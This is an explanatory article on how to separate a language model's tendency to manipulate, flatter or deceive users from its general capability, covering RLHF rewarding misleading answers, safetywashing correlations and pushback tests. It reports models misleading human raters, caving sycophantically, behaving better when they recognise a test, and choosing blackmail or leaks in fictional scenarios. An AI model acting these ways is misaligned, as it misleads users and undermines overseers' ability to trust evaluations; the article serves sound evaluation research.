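# Separating a language model's tendency to manipulate from its general capability

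## What a manipulation score can contain

Companies and researchers test large language models for manipulation, such as flattering a user into a wrong belief, stating falsehoods, or pressing a person toward a choice through fear or guilt. Such a test usually produces one number per model, for example the percentage of replies that show the behaviour. The number depends on how readily the model manipulates, but also on how much it knows, how well it argues and whether it recognises a test. These abilities tend to grow from one generation of models to the next, so when the number changes, evaluators need a way to tell which of these factors also changed.

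### How ratings can reward misleading answers

Much of the concern starts with a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: correctness, human approval and the reward model's score. Developers want correctness, but they collect the approval of human evaluators, who have limited time, overlook subtle errors and often approve answers that are merely assertive or long. They then train on the reward model's score, which reproduces the flaws in that approval. If a convincing wrong answer scores as high as a right one, a model can raise its score by misleading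 the people who rate it, even if no developer intended this. In the paper's experiments, human evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, while the share of correct answers barely rose.

Agreeing with the rater can pay in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a weight that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. Take a prompt in which the user asserts something false. Let p be the share of the model's replies that endorse the falsehood before this training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights on endorsing and on correcting replies. After training, the share of endorsing replies is

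p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

which exceeds p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose that the raters' taste for agreement makes m₁ twice m₀. A model that endorsed the false claim half the time ends at 67%. A model that knew the subject better, and endorsed the claim only 5% of the time, ends at about 9.5%. The raters' bias is identical in the two cases, and the increase is 17 points in one and less than 5 in the other. Knowledge thus affects how far a model drifts toward sycophancy during training, before anyone has run a test.

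Evidence is mixed on how strongly raters prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human ratings. For each, they calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, as a share of all comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworker judgements from the AI company Anthropic, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries. Much of this preference fell on cases where agreeing was right. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, though, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Because only some rating data push a model toward unwarranted agreement, a new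 model trained on ratings is not necessarily more manipulative than the last.

### Manipulation, sycophancy and deception

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary of research at Google DeepMind, contrasts two models that give healthcare advice. One gives facts that help the person make a well-informed decision, while the other uses fear to press the person into an ill-informed one. The second model's advice is manipulation, which influences people by misrepresenting information or bypassing their reasoning. Rational persuasion gives people evidence and reasons, which they can weigh and reject.

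Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties it to the target's lack of full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) ties it to bypassing or weakening the target's capacity to reason. An open appeal to guilt might count under the second definition but not the first, because the target can see what is going on. Tests built on these two definitions could therefore score the same transcripts differently.

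Evaluators also have to decide whether manipulation requires a bad result. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, which is present whenever someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which may not follow. Measuring a tendency requires the process definition, because an outcome definition leaves out failed attempts, so a model that tries to manipulate people and fails would get the same score as one that advises them honestly.

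Sycophancy is agreeing with or deferring to a user more than the evidence supports. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each user claim for validity before they grade the reply, and count agreement only where the context called for correction or qualification. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the prompt reveals, and intend this to exclude plain failures of competence. However, their measure averages agreement over all prompts that carry a false belief, so it can include errors caused by ignorance, which the model would also have made on a neutral question.

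The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This definition is based on outputs and their effects and assumes nothing about consciousness. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation and add that it is deliberate. This condition separates a lie from an honest error, but it is hard to test because the two can be worded identically.

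### Propensity, capability and efficacy

A model's propensity to do something is how readily it does it in a given kind of situation, when it is able to. Its capability is what it can do when it tries, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases a formal model of propensity on a further difference: more capability always helps with a task, while too much or too little of a propensity such as risk aversion can spoil the result. General capability is the common factor behind a model's scores on many tests of knowledge and reasoning, and is what people usually mean when they call one model stronger than another.

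Efficacy is how much a model's messages change people's beliefs or actions by any means, including honest argument. It depends on the audience and the topic as well as the model. A model could have high efficacy without manipulating anyone, or manipulate constantly with no effect.

### From an opportunity to a harm

These quantities fit together in a simple product:

rate of harm = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

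The three factors are the probability that a chance to manipulate arises, the probability that the model takes it, and the probability that the attempt works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three similar factors when it discusses how humans might lose control of AI systems: an enabling environment, a harmful propensity and sufficient capabilities.

Suppose two models each attempt manipulation in 10% of their chances, but the older model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the newer one in 40%. Harm per chance is 10% × 20% = 2% for the older model and 10% × 40% = 4% for the newer, twice as high even though their propensity is the same. If chances arise in one conversation out of twenty, the rates per conversation are 0.1% and 0.2%. If the newer model instead attempted manipulation in only 5% of its chances, still with 40% success, its harm per chance would be 2%, the same as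 the older model's, even though its propensity would be half as high.

What counts as an opportunity, an attempt or a success depends on the behaviour under test.

| Setting | Opportunity | Attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user disputes an answer | The model's first answer was correct and the user's objection is wrong | The model abandons the correct answer | The user comes away believing the wrong one |
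| A prompt creates pressure to lie | What the model holds true differs from what the prompt favours | The model states what it holds false | The reader believes the statement |
| The model argues for a position | The model has a goal of changing someone's mind | A reply contains a manipulative tactic | The tactic shifts the person's belief or action |
| A human evaluator checks an answer | The model's answer is wrong | The model supports it with a misleading argument | The evaluator approves it |

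The word "attempt" describes a reply and implies nothing about intention. People sometimes change their minds without being manipulated, so "success" in the third factor includes only the change beyond what an honest conversation would have produced. Many tests don't measure success at all. For example, the sycophancy test of Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives each model a fixed message and grades a single reply, with no live user whose beliefs could change.

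The product is exact as long as every success requires an attempt and every attempt requires an opportunity. But the factors may not be independent, which limits how well the second one isolates propensity. For example, a more capable model might attempt manipulation only where it is likely to work. Its attempt rate would then fall and its success rate would rise, partly because it chose better moments.

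### Four routes from capability to the score

Capability can move a score by at least four routes while the propensity stays where it was.

- A model that knows more gives more correct answers and so has more of them to abandon, which can raise its raw rate (the share of all test items that show the behaviour) even if it gives up the same fraction of them.
- A model that argues more competently changes more minds with each attempt, which raises any score that counts successes.
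- A model that is better at telling good objections from bad ones yields less often to the bad ones, which lowers its sycophancy score even if it is as ready as before to yield when in doubt.
- A model that recognises tests more often may behave better in them than it does with real users, which lowers the score and leaves its conduct in use unchanged.

There is evidence for two of these routes, persuasion and test recognition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 17 models in which each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.8 percentage points in persuasiveness. If that trend held, a model trained with 100 times as much compute as another would be about 3.6 points more persuasive, even if both had the same tendency to manipulate. The same report finds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and it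 reproduces reasoning text in which OpenAI's o3 model raises this possibility during an evaluation.

The first two routes raise scores and the other two usually lower them, so a stronger model's score can overstate or understate its tendency to manipulate, depending on what the test counts.

### Why a propensity belongs to a situation

How often a model attempts manipulation depends on its instructions, so even a perfect count of attempts would not give a single propensity for each model. When Akbulut and colleagues instructed a model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they instead gave it a covert goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did. The 30.3% figure is closer to a measure of capability, because it reflects what the model does on request. The 8.8% figure is a better measure of propensity, but only for a model with a covert goal and an instruction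 not to deceive. Neither figure measures how often the model manipulates ordinary users who ask it ordinary questions.

An average over several situations has the same problem. A test that drew half its conversations from each of those two conditions would report a rate of about 20%. If only one conversation in ten included the explicit instruction, the same model would score about 11%. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing propensity scores for shifting with the mixture of situations in the benchmark, and for confusing propensity with capability when the situations vary in difficulty.

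Smaller changes in context also matter. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversation history from a different persona also raised it, while long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly. Suppose a developer tests last year's model without user profiles and this year's with them, because the product now remembers its users. The scores could differ by seven points even if the two models had identical propensities in every situation. Users would experience a real change, but it would be caused by the profiles rather than the new model.

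When a new model replaces an old one, it matters which of the three factors changed, because each calls for a different fix. A rise in attempts suggests a problem in training, including the ratings and the reward model. If attempts succeed more often, cleaner ratings may do little, and limits on access or protections for users become more relevant. A rise in opportunities suggests a problem in where and how people deploy the model. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. A provider can't determine those propensities from a single harm rate. If the rate has fallen only because the newer model has more knowledge, reporting the drop as progress on manipulation would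 be safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

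## Testing whether a score tracks general capability

If general capability drives scores on a manipulation test, ranking many models by score should give roughly the same order as ranking them by capability, or the reverse order. Evaluators can check this before interpreting a new model's result. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for the check and applies it to a wide range of safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The aim was to find out which benchmark scores a developer could improve simply by training a larger model for longer.

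### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the scores of m models on b capability benchmarks in a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of benchmark weights (with squares that sum to one) for which the models' weighted totals differ most. The capability score of model i is its weighted total, (B·PC₁)ᵢ.
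4. Run the same models on the safety benchmark, with the scale turned so that higher means safer, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

The last step gives the capabilities correlation. This is a Spearman coefficient, so it uses only how the models rank on capability and on safety. It is +1 if the more capable model is always the safer one, −1 if the two rankings are exactly reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

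Suppose five models take two capability tests and a sycophancy test whose score is the share of non-sycophantic answers. When the two capability tests are positively correlated, the first principal component weights each by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean on one test and 1.5 below on the other, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 1.5) = −2.06. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

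| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capability score | Capability rank | Non-sycophantic answers | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | −2.06 | 1 | 62% | 4 |
| B | 50% | 50% | −0.50 | 2 | 66% | 5 |
| C | 60% | 40% | −0.35 | 3 | 55% | 3 |
| D | 70% | 60% | 0.85 | 4 | 48% | 1 |
| E | 80% | 80% | 2.06 | 5 | 51% | 2 |

The differences d between the two ranks are −3, −3, 0, 3 and 3, and their squares add up to 36. With n = 5 models,

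ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8

On this test, the more capable models tend to be more sycophantic, but the sample is only five models. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still occur 13% of the time (in 16 of the 120 possible orders).

A plain average of the capability tests would be simpler than a principal component. In the comments under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the team's post about the work, co-author Adam Khoja defended the component because it gives more weight to the benchmarks that separate models best, though he suspected that an average would lead to much the same conclusions.

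Ren and colleagues used twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They analysed 26 chat models, tuned to hold conversations and follow instructions, separately from 27 base models, trained only to predict text. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. One number therefore captures most of the variance between models, but it leaves out more than a quarter of it among chat models.

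Later data look similar. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a first component that explains 79.4% of the variance, and notes that this fits either a single underlying ability or several abilities that improve together. For someone evaluating manipulation, the distinction matters mainly when the relevant ability is narrow, such as reading a user's mood, because a general score might not reflect it.

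Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They had estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models, usually from the rule of thumb that compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. This correlation does not depend on which capability benchmarks they chose, so agreement between the two correlations makes it less likely that this choice produced the result.

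### What the 2024 survey found

Ren and colleagues compared their results with familiar cases to show what counts as a strong correlation. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%, which is their way of writing a coefficient of 0.815. The twelve capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

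| Benchmark | A higher score means that the model | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations more often | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | picks fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaves less harmfully in text-based adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | picks the user's preferred answer less often | −66.8% | −65.6% |
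| WMDP, biosecurity | knows less that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% | −92.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the survey correlated highly with capability. TruthfulQA is the most relevant to manipulation because researchers often use it to study truthfulness and deception. Its 817 questions invite false answers that many people believe. A model has to know the right answer to avoid the wrong one, so its score can rise just because it knows more. A developer would be safetywashing if they presented that rise as evidence that the model had become less deceptive.

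ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge may be more likely than benchmarks of propensity to measure capability, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation with capability each time.

These figures describe 26 early chat models, all with openly available weights, from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o to a recalculated capability ranking, it already scored clearly above the rest. The results for sycophancy and TruthfulQA are therefore evidence about models from 2023 and 2024, and extending them to current models would be a guess.

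### Why a negative correlation still matters

The sycophancy questions came from Model-Written Evals, a collection of test items that researchers produced with the help of language models. According to the appendix, the score is the rate at which a model selects the non-sycophantic answer. It doesn't account for what the model would have answered if the user had expressed no preference, so −66.8% means only that more capable models chose the user's preferred answer more often.

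Those models may have been readier to please. But a model also has to work out which answer the user prefers, and weak models may often fail to do so. Suppose each question has two options, and a model picks at random whenever it has missed the user's preference. Let r be the share of questions on which it notices the preference, and s the share of those on which it goes along. Its rate of sycophantic answers is

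r·s + (1 − r)·0.5

Two models might each go along with a user's preference 80% of the time when they notice it (s = 80%). A weak model that notices the preference on 20% of questions would have a sycophancy rate of 0.16 + 0.40 = 56%. A strong model that notices it on 90% would have a rate of 0.72 + 0.05 = 77%. Their safety scores would be 44% and 23%, even though they are equally sycophantic when they understand what the user wants. Ren and colleagues did not test whether stronger models score worse because they notice preferences more often, and their data can't separate this explanation from a real increase in sycophancy.

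A correlation of −66.8% does not enable safetywashing, because a developer who only made a model more capable would probably worsen its sycophancy score. The paper's table of ethics results therefore describes the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI correlations as low, but −66.8% is low only in the sense that it is less than 40%. Its magnitude nearly equals the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. Squaring it gives about 0.45, so the capability ranking accounts for about 45% of the variation in the sycophancy ranking. The paper's conclusion more accurately calls the negative correlation significant.

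An evaluator can learn little from the sign of a score's correlation with capability, as WMDP shows. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and its safety score falls as the model's accuracy rises. The score therefore has a strong negative correlation with capability, even though the test measures only knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring the sign when testing whether a benchmark belongs with a different concept from the one on its label. This rule is better for separating propensity from capability, because a score that falls with capability is as hard to compare across model generations as one that rises.

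When a new model scores worse than its predecessor on such a test, part of the drop probably comes from the gain in capability alone. This link between score and capability can also hide progress. If a developer trains a much stronger model and its sycophancy score stays level, the training may have reduced the model's readiness to please enough to offset the expected decline.

### How the choice of metric creates or removes the link

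Scores from the same test items can track general capability closely or hardly at all, depending on how evaluators calculate them. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time.

One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. If a(c) is the model's accuracy on the questions where its confidence is c, and E is the average over questions, the Brier score for the chosen answers splits into two parts:

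Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)·(1 − a(c))]

The first part is the calibration error, which is zero when stated confidence matches accuracy. The second part, the refinement term, does not depend on this match and shrinks toward zero as a model gets nearly everything right.

Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.24. Another model answers 90% correctly but always reports 98% confidence. Its calibration error is 0.08² = 0.0064, its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its Brier score is about 0.096. The overconfident model gets a much better (lower) Brier score because it answers more questions correctly.

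Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, correlated at 95.5% with accuracy on the same questions. The square root of the calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%. (Ren and colleagues reversed both scales so that higher meant better calibrated.) On two other question sets, calibration error correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 38.6% and 47.9%. Removing the refinement term removed most of the correlation with accuracy, but on one of the three sets the remaining correlation exceeded the paper's 40% threshold.

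The version of TruthfulQA in which models write their own answers shows a similar pattern. Its capabilities correlation among chat models was 32.8% when the score counted only whether an answer was true, and 72.9% when the answer also had to be informative. Any model can avoid a false answer by writing "I have no comment", but it needs knowledge to give one that is both true and informative. A deception test that counts only false statements might therefore correlate less with capability than one that also rewards helpfulness, but it would give full marks to a model that refused to answer anything.

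In the preprint *Safety, or Just Capability?*, five independent researchers (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found an equally wide gap on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76, while specificity, the share of harmless records that the model calls harmless, correlated at only +0.16.

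Specificity still isn't the better measure, because a model that called every record harmless would have perfect specificity but detect no unsafe records. F1 has the opposite weakness. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable R-Judge results, although all five could tell some unsafe records from harmless ones. An evaluator who picked a metric only for its low correlation with capability could end up measuring half of the behaviour, or a bias toward one answer.

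A safety score also depends on how evaluators count unusable answers. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the data it reads, more capable models gave usable output more often (a correlation of +0.55). Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave usable output on 116 of 300 items. Its safety score was 12.3% if Wang and colleagues counted the unusable output as successful attacks and 73.7% if they counted it as safe. A manipulation test can go wrong in the same way, because a weak model that produces gibberish has not manipulated anyone and could be scored as safe.

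### The same check on newer models

Ren and colleagues did not expect their sycophancy result to last. In a footnote to their post, adamk and colleagues write that truthfulness was less correlated with scale among weaker models than it later became, and they predict the same for sycophancy. If they are right, the negative correlation will weaken and may turn positive as models improve. A plausible reason is that once nearly all models can tell what a user wants to hear, stronger models still get better at spotting the user's mistakes.

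The audit by Wang and colleagues measures a harmful propensity in both older and newer models, though it includes no sycophancy test. The researchers placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and defined misalignment safety as the share of 100 decisions in which a model did neither. They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation between capability and misalignment safety was −0.44 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, −0.16 among all 40 models after the researchers added 19 newer ones, and +0.07 among those 19 alone.

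The data are too thin to conclude that the link between capability and misbehaviour had faded. The 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09 for the first correlation, from −0.54 to +0.22 for the second, and from −0.25 to +0.78 for the change between them, so all three include zero. Wang and colleagues also planned each round of additional models after seeing earlier results, and they describe the work as exploratory. The larger set of models therefore gives no firm evidence of a link in either direction, though it suggests that −0.44 is a poor guide to what the next model will do.

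The results within single developers vary even more. More capable models tended to be safer among Anthropic's five models (a correlation of +0.71) and OpenAI's eight (+0.59), but less safe among Meta's four (−0.40), Google's four (−0.60), Qwen's five (−0.90) and Mistral's four (−1.00). The average, weighted by the number of models, was −0.14, which is close to zero because strong correlations in opposite directions largely cancel out. Each correlation is also based on only a handful of models. If capability and safety were unrelated, one in 24 groups of four models would still line up in perfectly reversed order, as Mistral's did.

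Three models with about the same score on the combined knowledge measure also behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. The kind of knowledge that MMLU and GPQA test therefore does not explain these differences. They might come from training or from some other ability, such as recognising that a scenario is a test.

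Small panels of models also misled Wang and colleagues. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between judging risks well and refusing harmful work. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between specificity and MMLU shrank similarly, from +0.85 among the first nine models to +0.16 with 20.

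If two safety scores both track capability, they will agree with each other for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues used partial rank correlations to measure the agreement that capability doesn't explain. They ranked the models on each of the two safety scores and on capability, fitted a straight line predicting each safety rank from the capability rank, and correlated the residuals. The method is closely related to regression adjustment, which subtracts from a model's score the part that capability predicts.

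The strongest result was a partial correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when a prompt tries to trick them past their safeguards. It covered 19 models and had an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is reassuring but provides little evidence about safety in general. AgentHarm is also flawed because it counts a harmful task as safe when the model tries it and fails.

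Other partial correlations depended heavily on the metric. For the same 18 models, the partial correlation between R-Judge and misalignment safety was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored by specificity and −0.46 when it was scored by the share of unsafe records caught. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. With 18 models, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if its true size was at least about 0.62. The adjustment removes only what MMLU and GPQA measure, so skill at planning or using tools could still explain any remaining correlation.

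### What a correlation across models can establish

In their safetywashing argument, Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with general capabilities, and prefer benchmarks where the correlation is low, because a developer can raise a strongly correlated score without any work on safety. They would leave strongly correlated properties to improve as models grow.

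The method's weak point is inferring what a benchmark measures from a correlation. The paper says that a high correlation indicates that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". Commenting on the authors' post, shash42 objected that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two could rise together even if neither affected the other. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) supports the point about timing, reporting a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. A real decline in manipulation would therefore tend to correlate with capability, as would any other change that developers worked on steadily over the same years.

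shash42 added that the correlation could change without any change to the benchmark. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP would start to correlate positively with capability. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation on purpose by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training. Khoja largely agreed. He wrote that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks and should not be read as intrinsic or causal, which is a good deal more cautious than the paper's wording. He thought the method worked best among models made with the same training techniques, or within a single family. The single-developer results in the audit by Wang and colleagues show the price of that remedy, which is that very few models remain in each group.

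Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure the size of a change. Suppose test scores rise steadily with capability, from 90.1% for the weakest model to 90.9% for the strongest. The capabilities correlation is 100%, but no one could credibly call a gain of 0.8 points a breakthrough. Khoja accepted that the spread of scores across models matters. Evaluators should therefore report both the correlation and how many points the score changes between the weakest and strongest models.

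A better way to test what a benchmark measures is to compare it with other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. For each suspect benchmark, they calculated the difference between its average correlation with benchmarks for the same concept and its average correlation with benchmarks for another concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a question set about social stereotypes, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. This is stronger evidence of mislabelling than a high capabilities correlation alone, because a true measure of bias should at least agree with other measures of bias. It also supports an earlier finding by Ren and colleagues, who reported a capabilities correlation of 76.8% for the BBQ questions with a clear right answer.

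Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agree only weakly. A low capabilities correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it is named for, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A score made of pure noise would also be uncorrelated with capabilities. Someone building a sycophancy test would need to check its correlations with both MMLU and other sycophancy tests, and would want the 

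correlation with the other sycophancy tests to be higher.

Researchers could keep the correlated benchmarks and agree to compare training methods only on the same underlying model, so that capability stays roughly fixed. The Brier score is reasonable in that setting, but Ren and colleagues argue that people drop such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, and later work drifted away from them. The BBQ paper presented questions with clear answers as a point of comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the questions with clear answers as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

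That record makes the reply persuasive for scores that improve with capability, where a developer gains by dropping the control. Ren and colleagues do mention an exception, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, where researchers commonly hold the model constant. But when a score gets worse with capability, as sycophancy did in 2024, controlling for capability makes a strong new model look better. Its developer then has an incentive to keep the control and attribute any increase in sycophancy to the model's greater ability. That explanation might be correct, but a correlation across other companies' models can't confirm it. The developer would have to show that its new model is no more likely than the old one to agree with a mistaken user when both models know the right answer.

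## Counting the correct answers a model abandons

To test whether a new model gives in to mistaken users more readily than its predecessor on questions both can answer, evaluators first have to find out which questions each model answers correctly. In a pushback test, they do this by asking every question once before disagreeing with any answer. They can then separate the correct answers a model abandoned from the questions it could not answer to begin with.

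### Ask, record, object, ask again

A pushback test has four steps.

1. Ask the model a question that has a known correct answer, with no hint of what the user believes.
2. Record the answer and mark it right or wrong.
3. Object to the answer without offering any real evidence. The objection can be a bare expression of doubt, or it can name a particular wrong answer.
4. Ask for a final answer and mark it in the same way.

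Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, ran this test on four small open models, using multiple-choice questions. After the model picks an option, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model writes a free-form reply. Lee then reads the final choice from the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, because in pilot runs, software that searched the text for a letter often picked up options the model had only mentioned while reasoning.

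The length limit on replies affects how many correct answers a model abandons. Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4% of its correct answers to MMLU questions when Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (words or word fragments), and 13.6% when the limit was 1,024. OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when it had to respond at once, but gave up 19.7% of its correct answers when it could write a full reply. Even at 1,024 tokens, 6% of Qwen3-4B's replies reached the limit. The model gave up 38.7% of its correct answers in those replies, compared with 12.4% in complete ones. Evaluators comparing two generations of models therefore need to use the same limit for both, make it high enough for nearly all replies to finish, and report how many did not.

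### Regressive and progressive changes

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics problems and medical questions. Their objections to the models' answers had four cumulative levels: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and a made-up citation. Changes from a right answer to a wrong one, which they called regressive sycophancy, made up 14.66% of all cases. Changes from wrong to right, which they called progressive sycophancy, made up 43.52%. The overall sycophancy rate of 58.19% combines the two.

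*FIGS* (2026) criticises this total because it puts yielding to empty pressure and accepting a valid correction under one label. Whether a change from wrong to right reflects good judgement or mere readiness to yield is a separate question, but adding the two kinds of change makes the total hard to interpret in any case. Let a be the share of questions that the model first answers correctly, k the share of those correct answers that it abandons, and c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Then

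regressive share = a·k

progressive share = (1 − a)·c

With full replies, Lee's Qwen3-4B had a = 66.0%, k = 13.6% and c = 43.2%. The regressive share was 9.0% and the progressive share 14.7%. Adding them, as SycEval does, gives a sycophancy rate of 23.7%. Subtracting the regressive share from the progressive share gives a 5.7-percentage-point gain in accuracy. By SycEval's measure, nearly a quarter of the model's behaviour would therefore be sycophantic, even though the model had more correct answers after pushback.

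The total also depends on the model's knowledge, because as *a* rises, the regressive share tends to rise and the progressive share tends to fall. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two shares separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies SycEval at different stages of training and focuses on regressive changes.

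How often a model gives in also depends on how the objection is worded. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an alternative answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. SycEval had reported that models caved more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. When both objections named an answer, this result reversed in three of the five combinations of model and test format.

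SycEval's questions have no answer options, so another language model has to write the objections and grade the answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses GPT-5.5 to write the objections. If a developer switched to a model that writes better objections between two generations, the test would be harder for the second generation. Even when the same model writes the objections, they differ between the tested models because each objection responds to the tested model's own answer.

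Grading can add errors. Gupta and colleagues compared their grader with four people on 48 replies. The grader agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with one another, but when it disagreed, it nearly always rejected an answer the people had accepted. If a grader wrongly rejected 5% of correct final answers, a model that never abandoned a correct answer would appear to abandon 5% of them. This error largely cancels when evaluators compare two prompts on one model, as Gupta and colleagues did. It would cancel between two models only if the grader misjudged both equally often.

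### Splitting a change between knowledge and caving

SycEval's 14.66% is a raw rate, since it counts abandoned correct answers as a share of all questions. The cave rate counts them as a share of only the questions that the model first answered correctly. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses this smaller set of questions to define what it calls unsupported yielding. The two rates differ only by the share of questions that the model got right at the start, which for the moment can stand for what it knows:

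raw rate = share known × cave rate

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share known | 60% | 90% |
| Cave rate | 25% | 20% |
| Raw rate | 15% | 18% |

In this example the newer model gives up a smaller fraction of its correct answers, yet its raw rate is 3 points higher. To split that difference, multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other:

- effect of knowledge = (90% − 60%) × (25% + 20%)/2 = +6.75 points
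- effect of caving = (20% − 25%) × (60% + 90%)/2 = −3.75 points

The two effects add up to the 3-point rise. Knowledge contributes +7.5 points and caving −4.5 if knowledge changes first, or +6 and −3 if caving changes first. Averaging the two orders is a convention that avoids having to choose one, and the signs are the same either way.

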